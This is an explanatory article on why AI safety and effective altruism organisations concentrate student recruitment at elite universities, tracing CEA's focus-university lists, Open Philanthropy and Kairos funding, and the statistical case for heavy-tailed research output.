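# Elite university recruitment in AI safety and the argument from heavy-tailed talent

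## What is the argument for recruiting at elite universities?

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Organisations that want the field to grow have focused much of their student recruiting on a few highly selective universities, including Harvard, MIT, Stanford, Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge. They argue mainly that a small number of people produce most of the valuable research, and that such people are unusually common at these universities. They also expect graduates of these universities to gain influence over governments and companies. Critics reply that the universities select students partly for class and prestige, and that recruiters who rely on this selection do the same.

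"Elite" has no agreed definition. Writers on American universities often use the term Ivy-Plus, meaning the eight members of the Ivy League plus Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago. Oxbridge means Oxford and Cambridge. Recruiters' lists are looser. Around 2021, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports student groups, drew up a list of "focus universities" for extra support that included Berkeley, Georgetown, Swarthmore and Hong Kong University as well as the more obvious names.

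### The field and its student groups

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find the plain definition of AI safety simple and appealing but in tension with how many researchers and organisations in the field talk. Student recruiters mostly have a narrower worry, that future AI systems could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. Technical researchers look for ways to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, a problem they call alignment. Others work on governance, meaning the laws, standards and company rules that might reduce the danger.

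Much of AI safety's money and many of its recruits have come through effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. According to 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026), the president of the University of Pennsylvania's club explained the idea to newcomers by comparing guide dogs with eye surgery. Training one dog cost around $40,000 in 2013. Surgery to reverse the effects of trachoma, an eye infection that can blind, cost less than $20, so the price of one dog would pay for some 2,000 operations. Calculations like this led the early movement to focus on global poverty and disease. During the 2010s, many of its leaders and donors took up longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. On that view, a threat to human survival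 matters more than almost everything else. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces how effective altruism, the study of existential risk and AI safety came together in one community through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

AI safety and effective altruism groups overlap heavily but not completely. Gabriel Mukobi, who started Stanford's AI safety group in 2022, left effective altruism out of the email advertising its first seminar, according to the Anchorage Daily News feature *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). Many campuses now have separate groups for the two, partly because computer science students see no connection between the name "effective altruism" and their subject.

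A university group's term usually begins with emails to student lists and an introductory talk with free food. Its main activity is a reading group. In the most common early format, four to six students met with a facilitator for an hour and a half each week, after about two and a half hours of reading. They started with the basics of machine learning, moved on to the main alignment problems, and ended with careers in the field. The organisers also run retreats, talks by outside speakers, practical training and one-to-one conversations about what a member might do next. They direct the most enthusiastic members to workshops and research fellowships elsewhere; in the founding plan, Mukobi wrote of a "funnel" for the most promising candidates. People in the movement call this work field-building, which means recruiting, training, funding and connecting people so that a research field grows.

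The main funder is Coefficient Giving (2025). It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and works closely with the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes Coefficient Giving as the largest funder of AI safety work. CEA looks after the effective altruism groups. In 2025 Open Philanthropy handed the funding of most AI safety groups to Kairos, a field-building nonprofit.

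### Heavy tails and selection

The research argument starts from the claim that people's output is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large values make up a large share of the total. Wealth is heavy-tailed, since one billionaire can own more than everyone else in a room combined. Adult height varies much less, so adding one very tall person to the room hardly changes the average.

In an invented field of 100 researchers, ninety produce one unit of useful work each, nine produce ten each, and one produces 120, for a total of 300. The top 1% (one person) accounts for 40% of the total and the top 10% for 70%. These fractions are the field's top shares. A recruiter who adds ten people at random from the same pool should expect about 30 more units, while adding one more person like the top researcher would bring 120.

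That comparison assumes the recruiter can tell in advance who the 120-unit person is. Top shares describe ex-post performance, which is what people turned out to achieve. A recruiter has to rely on ex-ante performance, which is what one could expect of people given what is known about them at nineteen, and this may vary far less from person to person.

A second distinction is between a university selecting able people and making people more able. *Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) quotes the journalist Fareed Zakaria on the Indian Institutes of Technology, whose entrance exam admitted 5,000 of 300,000 candidates. Zakaria thought that such students would do well in any educational system. If he was right, the graduates' later success is a selection effect, meaning that it comes from whom the institutes admitted. The causal effect of attendance is whatever the institution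 adds, compared with the same student going elsewhere. A recruiter looking for researchers can ignore this distinction, because the able students are on campus either way. It matters more for the students the exam rejected, and for anyone who treats graduates' careers as proof of how able they were at the start.

### The argument from research talent

Arguments for recruiting at elite universities usually start with the case for recruiting anyone at all. Asya Bergal, who works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds such projects, makes this case in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026). She argues that if someone spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to make a career of research, instead of spending that time on their own research, they add almost a whole extra career. Bergal calls this the naive version of the argument and notes that it depends on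 how good the recruiter's own research would have been and how easily equally talented people can be persuaded.

To get from there to Harvard takes five further claims:

1. A small number of researchers produce most of the value.
2. Recruiters can recognise likely members of that small number early, well enough for it to be useful.
3. These people cluster at a few universities.
4. Students are still open to changing their career plans.
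5. A student group changes what some of them go on to do.

In this argument, the expected value a recruiting group adds each year through exceptional researchers is N × p × V × d, where N is the number of students it reaches that year, p is the fraction who would do exceptional research if they entered the field, V is the value of each such career, and d is how much the group raises an exceptional student's chance of entering. If the group reaches 200 students a year, p is one in a hundred and d is ten percentage points (all three numbers are made up), it adds one exceptional researcher every five years on average. On a campus where p is one in a thousand, it would have to reach 2,000 students a year for the same result.

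Only part of this argument favours elite campuses. Inequality of output makes V large, and the openness of students and the persuasiveness of groups make d large, but there is no obvious reason why either would be smaller at a big state university. The case for Harvard in particular depends on p, and therefore on how much talent clusters there. Early recognition helps at any university, because organisers can spend their limited time on the students who seem most likely to matter. But if organisers can recognise such students very well, they learn less from the university's name.

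Clustering can mean density, the share of a university's students above some bar of ability, or count, the number above it. A university of 5,000 students with 10% above the bar has 500 of them, fewer than the 800 at a university of 40,000 with 2% above it. An organiser who can speak to only a few hundred people will care about density, while a funder who can pay for many organisers, or for a good way of searching a large campus, has reason to care about count.

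Early statements of the strategy rely on different parts of this chain. The best known is by Claire Zabel, a grantmaker who by then had made tens of millions of dollars of grants for community-building. CEA quoted her when it announced the Campus Specialist programme, a since-discontinued scheme to employ full-time organisers. Zabel thought top universities might be the best place in the world to recruit, since she knew of nowhere else with "such a density of extremely gifted people (and people who will become very influential)". She added that students spend a long time there, at what seemed to her "the critical age for taking on new values and career plans". These are claims about clustering and openness. She left unstated the assumptions that gifted people matter so much more than others that their density should decide where to recruit, and that outreach works.

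CEA's own argument is more about the number of promising people. It said that hundreds of thousands of talented, ambitious and altruistic people are at the world's top universities. It hoped that its best organisers would each help about ten people a year into high-impact careers, and it valued each year's ten recruits at around $80 million, assuming that each would add $2 million of value a year for forty years and discounting the future at 20% a year. This estimate assigns the same value to all ten, so it doesn't rely on heavy tails. If output is as unequal as the research argument holds, one or two of the ten would account for most of the value, and an organiser who missed them would achieve much less than the average suggests.

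CEA warned that the true figure was lower, perhaps several-fold, because some recruits would have found effective altruism anyway. The programme's counterfactual impact excludes those recruits, so it can be small even where a group's alumni are impressive. The Penn club's president had come across effective altruism in high school, and he revived the club himself after arriving at the university and finding its online workspace empty.

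The claim about unequal output appears most plainly in a footnote to a 2022 guide for people starting AI safety groups. Its author wrote that research impact is heavy-tailed and that the most influential machine learning researchers have about 1,000 times as many highly influential citations, but did not specify whether the comparison was with the median researcher or someone far lower down. The author allowed that engineering and other roles might be less unequal. On the basis of the citation gap, the author advised organisers to favour students especially likely to become very talented. This assumes that such students can be recognised early, whereas citations measure influence only after research is published. Nothing in the footnote requires recruiting at an elite university, and the same guide told readers that they did not need to be at a top computer science university to start a group.

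The assumption is still in use. Kairos (2026) announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving and plans that include new groups at top universities. In a footnote, it says that "we assume heavy-tailed returns to talent". Its staff therefore concentrate on the people who look most promising, perhaps the top 10% in its research programme and the top 30% in its fellowship for group organisers. The staff have already seen these people work, but it is harder to judge how promising first-year students are at an introductory talk.

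### The argument from later influence

Zabel's parenthesis about people "who will become very influential" belongs to a separate argument. The argument is that a fairly small number of officials, executives and donors will largely decide how societies develop and regulate AI, that graduates of a few universities will hold a disproportionate share of those positions, and that what students come to believe about AI at twenty will still affect what they do once they have power. The second claim fits common observation. Jonathan Wai of the University of Arkansas told TIME, for *The Best Colleges for Future Leaders 2025* (2025), that the public greatly underestimates how many influential Americans attended a small set of highly selective universities. The third claim is the most demanding, because a conviction may have to last through twenty years of career and competing loyalties.

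Recruiters have often treated the two arguments as one. CEA chose its focus universities mainly by their record of highly influential graduates, and gave Nobel prize winners, politicians and major philanthropists as examples. A Nobel prize is a sign of research ability, but winning a seat in a legislature may depend more on confidence, money and connections. The Anchorage Daily News feature describes a strategy of sending young people into top companies to press for change from inside, with colleges as both a pathway to prestige and a recruiting ground for idealistic talent. A university could serve one of these purposes much better than the other.

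### The objection from class and prestige

A place at Harvard or Oxford is evidence of ability, but also of good schooling and of parents who understood the admissions process and could pay for help with it. Of two equally gifted applicants, the one from the richer family probably has a better chance of getting in. A recruiter who treats the university's name as a measure of talent will therefore overrate some of its students and miss many able people who didn't go there. If talent is heavy-tailed, missing those people is a serious error, because one of them might have contributed more than all the recruits combined.

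The objection also applies to the evidence for clustering. Lauren Rivera, who teaches management at Northwestern University, has observed that top consulting firms often decide whom to interview by alma mater and even keep quotas for individual schools, TIME reports. A university where an employer actively recruits is called a target school. Graduates of these universities do well partly because of the name, so their careers don't prove that they are exceptionally talented. The movement's own tallies have a similar weakness. CEA cited a survey in which groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40–55% of the impact that respondents credited to groups of any kind, but that share depends on where groups existed and how well staffed they were, as well as on who the students were.

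Once students have joined a group, family money can again affect who gets ahead. When Open Philanthropy decided to stop paying undergraduate organisers, one reader objected that this would give an advantage to students who could afford to work for free.

A defender of the research argument can grant most of this. The argument requires only that admission raise p by enough to justify concentrating effort, even if admission is an imperfect measure of ability. How much it raises p is an empirical question. For the influence argument, a university that selects for wealth and connections may be a better place to look for future officials, because both help people into office. Anyone who relies on that argument has to accept recruiting some students for advantages unrelated to talent.

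## How did AI safety recruitment come to centre on a few universities?

### CEA's focus universities

CEA began to concentrate on a few campuses before most AI safety groups existed, partly because it was short of staff. Its Community Building Grants had been paying organisers in cities, countries and universities, but in August 2020 it stopped taking most new applications to review the scheme. Hiring was the main burden. CEA had found strong organisers for New York and Cambridge by running open recruitment rounds with the local groups, but these rounds left its staff less time to support the organisers they already paid. In 2021 CEA reopened the scheme to university groups, but only at its focus universities.

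The list covered 19 groups at 16 universities. Twelve of the universities were American: Harvard, Yale, Princeton, Columbia, Penn, MIT, Stanford, Berkeley, Caltech, Chicago, Georgetown and Swarthmore. Three were British: Oxford, Cambridge and the London School of Economics (LSE). The other was Hong Kong University. CEA gave the most weight to a university's record of influential graduates, and some to rankings, to regions whose global influence was growing quickly, and to the quality of the existing group and its leaders.

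Many of the universities that AI safety recruiters later concentrated on were ones that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had picked for reasons other than strength in AI. One reader of the announcement of CEA's choices suggested adding Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, UCLA and Johns Hopkins, partly because they were strong in AI.

CEA still gave groups at other universities online materials, advice and money for events, and those groups could ask a separate grantmaker, the EA Infrastructure Fund, to pay an organiser. Focus universities got more of CEA's time, first access to new programmes and a simpler way to get organisers paid. CEA described this as a pilot and expected to add universities as its team grew.

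### The Campus Specialist programme

In autumn 2021 CEA replaced the university grants with the Campus Specialist programme. The grants had lasted only a year at a time, and CEA admitted that the insecurity had distressed some organisers. CEA would employ Campus Specialists for at least two years. A new graduate in the United States would start on $66,900 to $80,000 and could spend 30% of working hours on other projects. Specialists didn't need to have attended the university where they worked.

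CEA wanted at least a dozen top universities to have a "Campus Centre" by 2024, with an office, a team of full-time staff and dozens of engaged students. It hoped each centre would help at least eight people a year start a career working on an important problem. CEA told applicants that a founder might be managing a budget of several million dollars within three years.

The case for permanent staff came from Stanford, where the student group fell quiet in 2016 when its members graduated and moved away. For a few years it had one active member. CEA thought that the movement had probably missed out on several people as good as those the group had produced earlier as a result. Buck Shlegeris, then a manager of the Infrastructure Fund, thought there was an 80% chance that some students should spend the equivalent of at least one full-time year on their university's group before graduating. This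 applied to students who were able to organise, didn't hate the work and attended a suitable university whose group had fewer than two full-time workers.

CEA closed the programme in 2022, within a year of launching it, along with the rest of its focus-university work. The head of its groups team explained that the team had tried to serve new university groups, established university groups and city groups, and had served the established university groups least well. The programme for new groups had supported 32 groups and received an average rating of 9.1 out of 10. At the focus universities, demand for basic help had more than tripled in a year, and the weekly remote calls with managers were less useful than CEA had hoped.

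Organisers' ratings supported this account. In January 2022, CEA asked full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford to rate the help they had received on a scale from 1 to 7. CEA's services averaged 4.2, and services from other organisations and funders averaged 5.1. Among organisers of less established groups at focus universities, the averages were 4.8 and 5.4 respectively. CEA said the comparison may have been slightly unfair to it, because it had divided its own services into finer categories and some of its retreats were for less experienced people than the respondents. It also worried that it was discouraging others from trying something better by appearing to own the whole area.

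In its announcement, CEA called the closure a tactical shift in where funding came from and "not a signal about impact". That is believable, because the faults CEA listed were in its own services and Open Philanthropy took over the funding straight away. But the early closure meant CEA never found out whether permanent staff made as much difference as it had expected.

### Funding for any university

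Open Philanthropy launched two fellowships in 2022, partly to replace work CEA had stopped. The Century Fellowship offered a few promising people two years of support at over $100,000 a year. The University Organizer Fellowship paid organisers and covered their groups' expenses. When Bergal and Zabel announced the programmes, they opened the second to groups at any university. Bergal wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund "a much wider set of student groups" than CEA had. Open Philanthropy also accepted applicants who had no particular university in mind.

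Funding did reach universities beyond CEA's focus universities. Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship* page gives a total of about $6.8 million for 2022 to 2024. An earlier version of the page listed the supported institutions alphabetically, and the first ten were Ateneo de Manila, the Australian National University, Bern, Boğaziçi, Brown, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, Chalmers, Claremont McKenna, and the College of William & Mary. Of these, only Cambridge had been a CEA focus university. The list gives no amounts, though, so support at each institution could have ranged from a small food budget to a full-time salary.

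### From effective altruism groups to AI safety groups

While the funding was changing hands, students were starting to organise around AI safety itself. A ready-made course made this easier. Richard Ngo, an AI governance researcher at OpenAI, had written a reading list on alignment in January 2021, and the Cambridge effective altruism group ran it as an online course open to anyone. Organisers elsewhere could copy the course or advertise the online version. In the spring of 2022, groups at nine universities ran it locally, including Georgia Tech, Virginia and Northwestern as well as Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard, MIT and Stanford. At Georgia Tech, about 30 of the 33 participants had never been involved with the campus effective altruism group, which suggested that a separate club could reach different people.

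The 2022 guide for new AI safety groups reported 16 known university groups with significant AI safety activity, compared with more than 80 effective altruism groups. By November the count had risen to about 30. Nine of the groups named in the guide were at CEA focus universities. Others were at Warwick, Imperial College London, New York University (NYU) and Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal. So even the early groups extended beyond CEA's list, although they were heavily concentrated at universities on it.

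A nonprofit called the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative handles much of the funding for Harvard's AI Safety Student Team and for MIT AI Alignment. Open Philanthropy gave it $387,741 for outreach and teaching, including support for the two student groups. *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — Harvard AI Safety Team*, a grant record from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, lists a further $550,000 in November 2023 for work with Harvard students. Open Philanthropy later added $1,170,000 for the operating costs of both student groups. These budgets are the size of a small organisation's rather than a student club's, and they closely resemble CEA's plan for Campus Centres.

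A Washington Post feature, reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News, brought the clubs to wider notice in July 2023. It reported that AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe over the previous year and a half. Open Philanthropy's fellowship had paid many of the groups' leaders. At Stanford, two professors who taught a first-year class on human extinction had received more than $1.5 million to set up the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, which funded student research, held an annual conference and sponsored a student group.

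Two of the feature's figures are easy to misread. It said that a student leader could earn up to $80,000 a year, with another $14,500 towards health insurance and a group budget of up to $100,000. The $80,000 was the top of the range for an undergraduate organising full time in the United States. Open Philanthropy paid part-time organisers in proportion, and most worked 15 hours a week or less. At the top rate, 15 hours a week comes to about $30,000 a year, if full time is 40 hours. The feature also said that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a pipeline of talent to fight rogue AI. That sum included think tanks, YouTube channels, prizes and research grants, and student groups received only a small part of it.

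The critics the Post interviewed objected more to what the students were learning than to where they studied. Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team, thought talk of extinction had hijacked the conversation, and she and others complained that it drew attention away from harms AI already causes, such as racial bias in mortgage decisions. Paul Edwards, one of the two Stanford professors, worried that the movement's online forums were replacing expert review. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that present and future harms both arise because AI systems don't behave as their makers intended, and that funders had neglected the speculative harms.

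### CEA's second attempt

CEA returned to a short list in July 2024, when it began giving extra help to 15 organisers at Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Penn, Oxford and Cambridge. All ten universities had been on the 2021 list, but CEA dropped Princeton, Caltech, Georgetown, Swarthmore, LSE and Hong Kong University. The remaining universities were all American or British, and none had been chosen for its region's growing influence.

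CEA's aims had changed very little. It wants at least ten groups at top universities to be performing exceptionally by June 2027. Each group should produce at least eight highly engaged people a year who take significant action on effective altruist principles, the same number CEA had set for a Campus Centre. CEA also wants each group to put at least 50 students a year through an introductory course and send 15 to 20 members to conferences. It defines top universities as those where an unusually high share of graduates become influential leaders, thinkers and philanthropists. This definition again relies on the argument from later influence, and only the word "thinkers" covers research talent.

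The head of CEA's university groups team said in a personal comment on the announcement that he was sad that a small fraction of people have such outsized opportunities to shape the world. But he thought that because they do, CEA should try to interest them in its ideas.

CEA wants the pilot's groups to start from general principles and let students choose a cause, so the pilot is not an AI safety programme. CEA noted that single-cause groups were already flourishing on many campuses. It also ran the pilot alongside a much broader mentoring scheme, which reached 189 organisers from 34 countries in 2024. By this time, effective altruism and AI safety groups were becoming separate in funding as well as in name. Open Philanthropy handed responsibility for funding effective altruism groups to CEA and continued to fund AI safety groups itself. From January 2025, it also stopped paying undergraduates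 for their time, though it continued to pay graduate students.

### Kairos and the Pathfinder Fellowship

Open Philanthropy kept responsibility for the AI safety groups for only a few more months. In July 2025, *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced that Kairos, an organisation started in mid-2024, would take over. Kairos had said at its launch that its mentoring scheme for group organisers came out of the groups team at CEA, which had given up the focus universities in 2022. Open Philanthropy said that organisers benefited from more active support than it could provide. Like CEA in 2022, it insisted that its view of the groups' value had not changed.

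Pathfinder gives each new group $500 to start with, then further funding based on a budget that the organisers draw up with an experienced mentor. Organisers also get workshops, a library of guides and introductions to other organisers. Kairos kept roughly the same standard for admitting organisers as Open Philanthropy had used, and planned to fund groups at similar levels. Groups that don't need a mentor can apply for funding alone.

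The fellowship has spread far beyond the original focus universities. In autumn 2025, Kairos had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries, more than three times as many universities as CEA had listed in 2021. The Pathfinder website quotes praise from organisers at Turin, Durham and the Fundação Getulio Vargas in Brazil, as well as Oxford, Cornell and Chicago. By 2026 the programme had grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100, and its latest round began on 7 August. Kairos has since raised $50 million, which has to fund all its programmes for two years. Its plans for the student groups include paying regional organisers who each look after many campuses.

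In July 2026, Chin and Rodskog (2026) announced a project, funded by Kairos, to find students who might start AI safety groups. In *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, they reported that only 37 of the top 100 American universities had such a group, and that about 200,000 students attended top-30 universities without one. In their view, many universities lack a group because one forms only when a student already knows about AI safety, knows that support exists and is willing to go first.

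The AI Safety Seeding Initiative's priority list has 36 universities and colleges, including Duke and Penn, large state universities such as Ohio State and Texas A&M, the historically Black institutions Howard and Spelman, and small colleges such as Pomona and Bowdoin. Chin and Rodskog also named Wisconsin–Madison and Boston University as places outside the highest tier that already have strong groups. They began with the United States because they had few staff and knew its universities best, and they expect to expand abroad.

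Several universities on the priority list had come up before. NYU was one of the campuses the Post named in 2023. Open Philanthropy had supported organisers at Claremont McKenna and at William & Mary, though possibly for effective altruism groups. Penn had been on both of CEA's lists, yet in August 2026 Hazem (2026), an organiser there, was still looking for people to help restart its AI safety group. Hazem had also tried and failed to find founders for effective altruism groups at Swarthmore, another of the 2021 focus universities, and at three other colleges near Philadelphia. A place on a funder's list has not been enough to keep a group going, and Stanford's experience after 2016 seems to have been fairly ordinary.

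### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy's published grants are a rough test of how concentrated the strategy was. Besides its grants to groups at Harvard, MIT and Stanford, the funder repeatedly supported a summer research fellowship at the University of Chicago for undergraduates and graduate students. *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2023)*, an entry on Longterm Wiki, which copies grant records, lists $285,000 for that year. The site's entries for 2024 and 2025 list $301,800 and $380,800, and the 2025 figure covers both the university and a partner organisation.

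Other funding supported groups on many campuses. Open Philanthropy paid $250,000 for Kuhan Jeyapragasan to travel between American universities helping their effective altruism groups, and gave Kairos $886,285 to provide advising, workshops and mentoring for AI safety groups.

| Open Philanthropy's support | Universities | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, three grants | Harvard and MIT | $2,107,741 |
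| Stanford Existential Risk Initiative | Stanford | more than $1,500,000 |
| Existential Risk Laboratory, 2023–2025 | Chicago | $967,600 |
| University Organizer Fellowship, 2022–2024 | many | $6,798,374 |
| Kairos, group support | many | $886,285 |
| Travelling organiser | several in the US | $250,000 |

Four universities account for about $4.6 million of this, or 37%. The other $7.9 million went to programmes that served many campuses. The 37% understates how much the elite universities received, because some of the fellowship money also went to Cambridge and probably to most of the other focus universities. If half of the fellowship money went to focus universities, their total share would be about 64%. But the Stanford and Chicago grants also paid for research and conferences, so not all of that money was for recruitment. These figures exclude CEA's own spending and the Infrastructure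 Fund's grants. Including at least CEA's spending would raise the share.

The difference is much larger per group. In late 2025, Kairos reported distributing more than $1.4 million while its network grew to nearly 100 AI safety groups, or about $14,000 per group. The Harvard and MIT groups received $1.17 million, or $585,000 each, roughly forty times as much. The grants may have covered different lengths of time, and the Harvard and MIT groups have to pay Boston salaries and rents, but neither is likely to explain a gap of that size. Since 2022, students almost anywhere have been able to get enough money to start a reading group, but money for an office and permanent staff has gone to far fewer places. The clearest cases are at universities that CEA had put on its list in 2021.

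## How unequal is research impact?

One reason to spend far more on groups at Harvard and MIT than on groups elsewhere would be that a few of their members will produce much more useful research than the rest. Career records from other fields give some idea of how unequal output can be, but they measure how people actually performed, not how promising they looked as students.

### Normal, log-normal and power-law distributions

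Adult height roughly follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Most people are close to the average, and extreme heights are so rare that nobody is twice as tall as average. Normal distributions tend to arise when many small influences add together.

When many random factors multiply rather than add, the result tends to be a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve. *Extremes, Outliers, and GOATs* uses adult weight as an example. The heaviest person ever reliably measured weighed almost eight times the current American average.

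In a power law, the number of people above a given value shrinks by the same factor every time the value doubles. If a third as many people have over $2 million as have over $1 million, then a third as many have over $2 billion as have over $1 billion. The fraction of people above x is (m/x)^α, where m is the lowest value the law covers and a smaller α means more inequality. In a log-normal distribution, the number shrinks by a larger factor with each doubling, so the very largest values are rarer.

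Researchers can seldom tell a power law from a log-normal in real data. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law makes a straight line, while a log-normal bends downwards. But the bend can be so slight that the line looks straight over a wide range, and it is clearest among the most extreme values, where there are very few people. Daniel and Todd's 2021 review, *How much does performance differ between people*, describes how Clauset, Shalizi and Newman re-examined 24 datasets that earlier papers had presented as power laws. They ruled out a power law for seven, and for 16 of the other 17, another heavy-tailed distribution fitted about as well.

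Two power-law fits to the same data can imply very different levels of inequality. Michael Tauberg used two software packages to fit a power law to the number of weeks that novelists spent on the *New York Times* bestseller list. One package gave an exponent of 2.08 and the other 2.20 (these exponents are α plus one). The first implies that the top 1% of these novelists hold about 71% of the weeks, and the second implies 46%.

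### From spread to top share

For a log-normal distribution, the top share depends on a single number, σ, which is the standard deviation of the logarithm of output. The top fraction p of people produce this share of the total:

Φ(σ − z)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below x, and z is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability p. For the top 1%, z is about 2.33.

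The formula comes from weighting people by how much they produce. If output is log-normal and you pick a person at random, the logarithm of their output, measured in standard deviations from the mean, is a standard normal variable. If you instead pick a unit of output at random and ask who produced it, productive people come up more often. This shifts the bell curve up by σ standard deviations without changing its shape. The chance that the unit came from someone above z is therefore the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z − σ, which is Φ(σ − z).

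| σ | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 10% | 99th percentile as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 12% | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 22% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 9.2% | 39% | 10 |
| 2 | 37% | 76% | 105 |

Daniel and Todd count all log-normal distributions as heavy-tailed, which includes every row of this table. But in the top row, the best 1% produce barely more than an equal share, so a recruiter also needs to know how heavy the tail is. The invented field of 100 researchers, in which one person produced 40% of the total, corresponds to a σ of about 2.1.

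A commenter from the finance industry made much the same complaint when the review appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter tested the common argument that research ability must be heavy-tailed because it is the product of several traits, such as intelligence and effort. When the commenter multiplied two traits that each varied as much as IQ, the top 1% held only 1.6% of the total. The commenter did welcome the review's practical advice to stop treating "heavy-tailed" as a yes-or-no property and ask what share the top 1% or 0.1% hold.

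### Papers, citations and ordinary jobs

Among the measures that Daniel and Todd counted as heavy-tailed, the top 1% held from 4% to over 80% of the total. The highest figure was for the market value of companies backed by Y Combinator, a startup investor. Scientific papers were at the bottom of the range.

| Measure | Share of the top 1% | 99th percentile as a multiple of the median | One in 10,000 as a multiple of the median |
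|---|---|---|---|
| Donations by respondents to a 2019 survey of effective altruists | 57% | 160 | – |
| Weeks on the bestseller list, among novelists with at least six | 46% | 26 | 1,200 |
| Citations to papers in *Nature*, among authors roughly above average | 26% | 16 | 400 |
| Career citations, among scientists with long careers | 7.2% | 7.5 | 25 |
| Career papers, among scientists with long careers | 4.0% | 3.8 | 8.5 |
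| Output of cooks and similar workers | 3.7% | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The two rows on long careers come from a model that Sinatra and colleagues fitted to the records of 2,887 physicists. Each had published for at least twenty years, with at least ten papers in total and at least one every five years. On these figures, a physicist in the top 1% receives about seven times as many citations as the average physicist in the sample. If citations were a fair measure of worth, finding one such person would be worth about seven ordinary recruits, compared with forty in the invented field.

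Among these physicists, the top 10% hold 34% of the citations. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* quotes, and then examines, the common claim that the top 10% of scientists get five times more citations than the other 90%. For these physicists, the claim is roughly right if it compares the average member of each group, but wrong if it compares totals, because the other 90% together have nearly twice as many citations as the top 10%.

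The *Nature* row looks much more unequal, but it describes a different population. It includes only authors who already had roughly above-average citations in one very prestigious journal, divides the credit for each paper among its authors, and relies on a fitted power law. Daniel and Todd suspect that output often becomes more unequal as a group becomes more select, though they don't know how general this is. The physicists' figures understate inequality for anyone recruiting students, because they leave out people who wrote a paper or two and left science. Including them would lower the average and increase the share of the top 1%.

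The 3.7% figure for cooks seems to be a mistake. It is meant to describe a normal distribution in which even the best worker in 10,000 produces only 2.2 times as much as the median worker. If the top 1% produced 3.7% of the total, their average output would be 3.7 times the overall average, which is impossible in that distribution. Daniel and Todd give a standard deviation of 32% of the mean for these jobs, which implies a share of about 1.9%. For the same reason, their 3.0% for simpler jobs, such as delivering mail, should be about 1.5%. They warned readers that they hadn't checked every spreadsheet thoroughly. The correction matters because they used the closeness of 3.7% to the 4.0% for scientific papers to show that thin and heavy tails can be hard to tell apart in practice. With the corrected figure, the top 1%'s share is about twice as large for scientific papers as for cooks.

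Another commenter questioned the review's explanation of the contrast, which linked thin tails to less complex jobs. The commenter thought the contrast depended on how easily others could reproduce the product. Any number of people can read the same paper, but a cook can feed only so many. The authors agreed that complexity was at least not the only cause. If the commenter is right, some jobs within AI safety will be more unequal than others, because every laboratory can use the same good paper, while an hour of mentoring helps one person.

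### A dispute over measurement

Management researchers long assumed that people's performance follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and sometimes removed unusually productive workers from their data to make it fit. *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) challenged this assumption with 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. For the 490,185 researchers, it counted papers published between January 2000 and June 2009 in the top five journals of each of 54 fields. A power law fitted better than a normal distribution in all 54 fields. In agriculture, the normal distribution predicted about 35 people with ten or more papers, but there were 460.

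This is strong evidence against the bell curve but much weaker evidence for a power law. The agricultural researchers averaged 1.91 papers, with a standard deviation of 2.54. A bell curve with those values would give more than a fifth of them a negative number of papers, so almost any skewed distribution would have fit the data better. O'Boyle and Aguinis compared the power law only with the bell curve, and a log-normal might have fit just as well. They also left out everyone who had published nothing in the chosen journals.

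Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the measures may have produced the extreme skew. They listed seven conditions a measure should meet before anyone uses it to draw conclusions about how performance is distributed. One is that it should cover the full range of performers. Part of the disagreement is about what "performance" means, with Beck and colleagues concerned with what workers do and O'Boyle and Aguinis with the results.

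For example, O'Boyle and Aguinis used NBA players' career points, which are very unequal, but points per minute on court have no heavy tail, according to Beck and colleagues. Coaches give better scorers more minutes, and those players last longer in the league, so a modest advantage in scoring rate can become a very large one in career points.

Something similar probably happens in research, where people who publish well early on get the permanent jobs, the grants and the best students. Where jobs and grants are limited, career totals exaggerate what a field gains by recruiting one more star, because someone else would have had that job and those grants and done some of the work. Minutes in a game are limited in the same way, so if a star player had taken up another sport, someone else would have played those minutes and scored some of the points.

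### Why a few people produce so much

The physicist William Shockley suggested in 1957 that publishing a paper takes several abilities whose effects multiply. He listed eight, including thinking of a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write it up, and persisting through revisions. Someone who is 25% better than a colleague at each of the eight would publish about six times as many papers. If the effects added instead, the same person would publish only 25% more.

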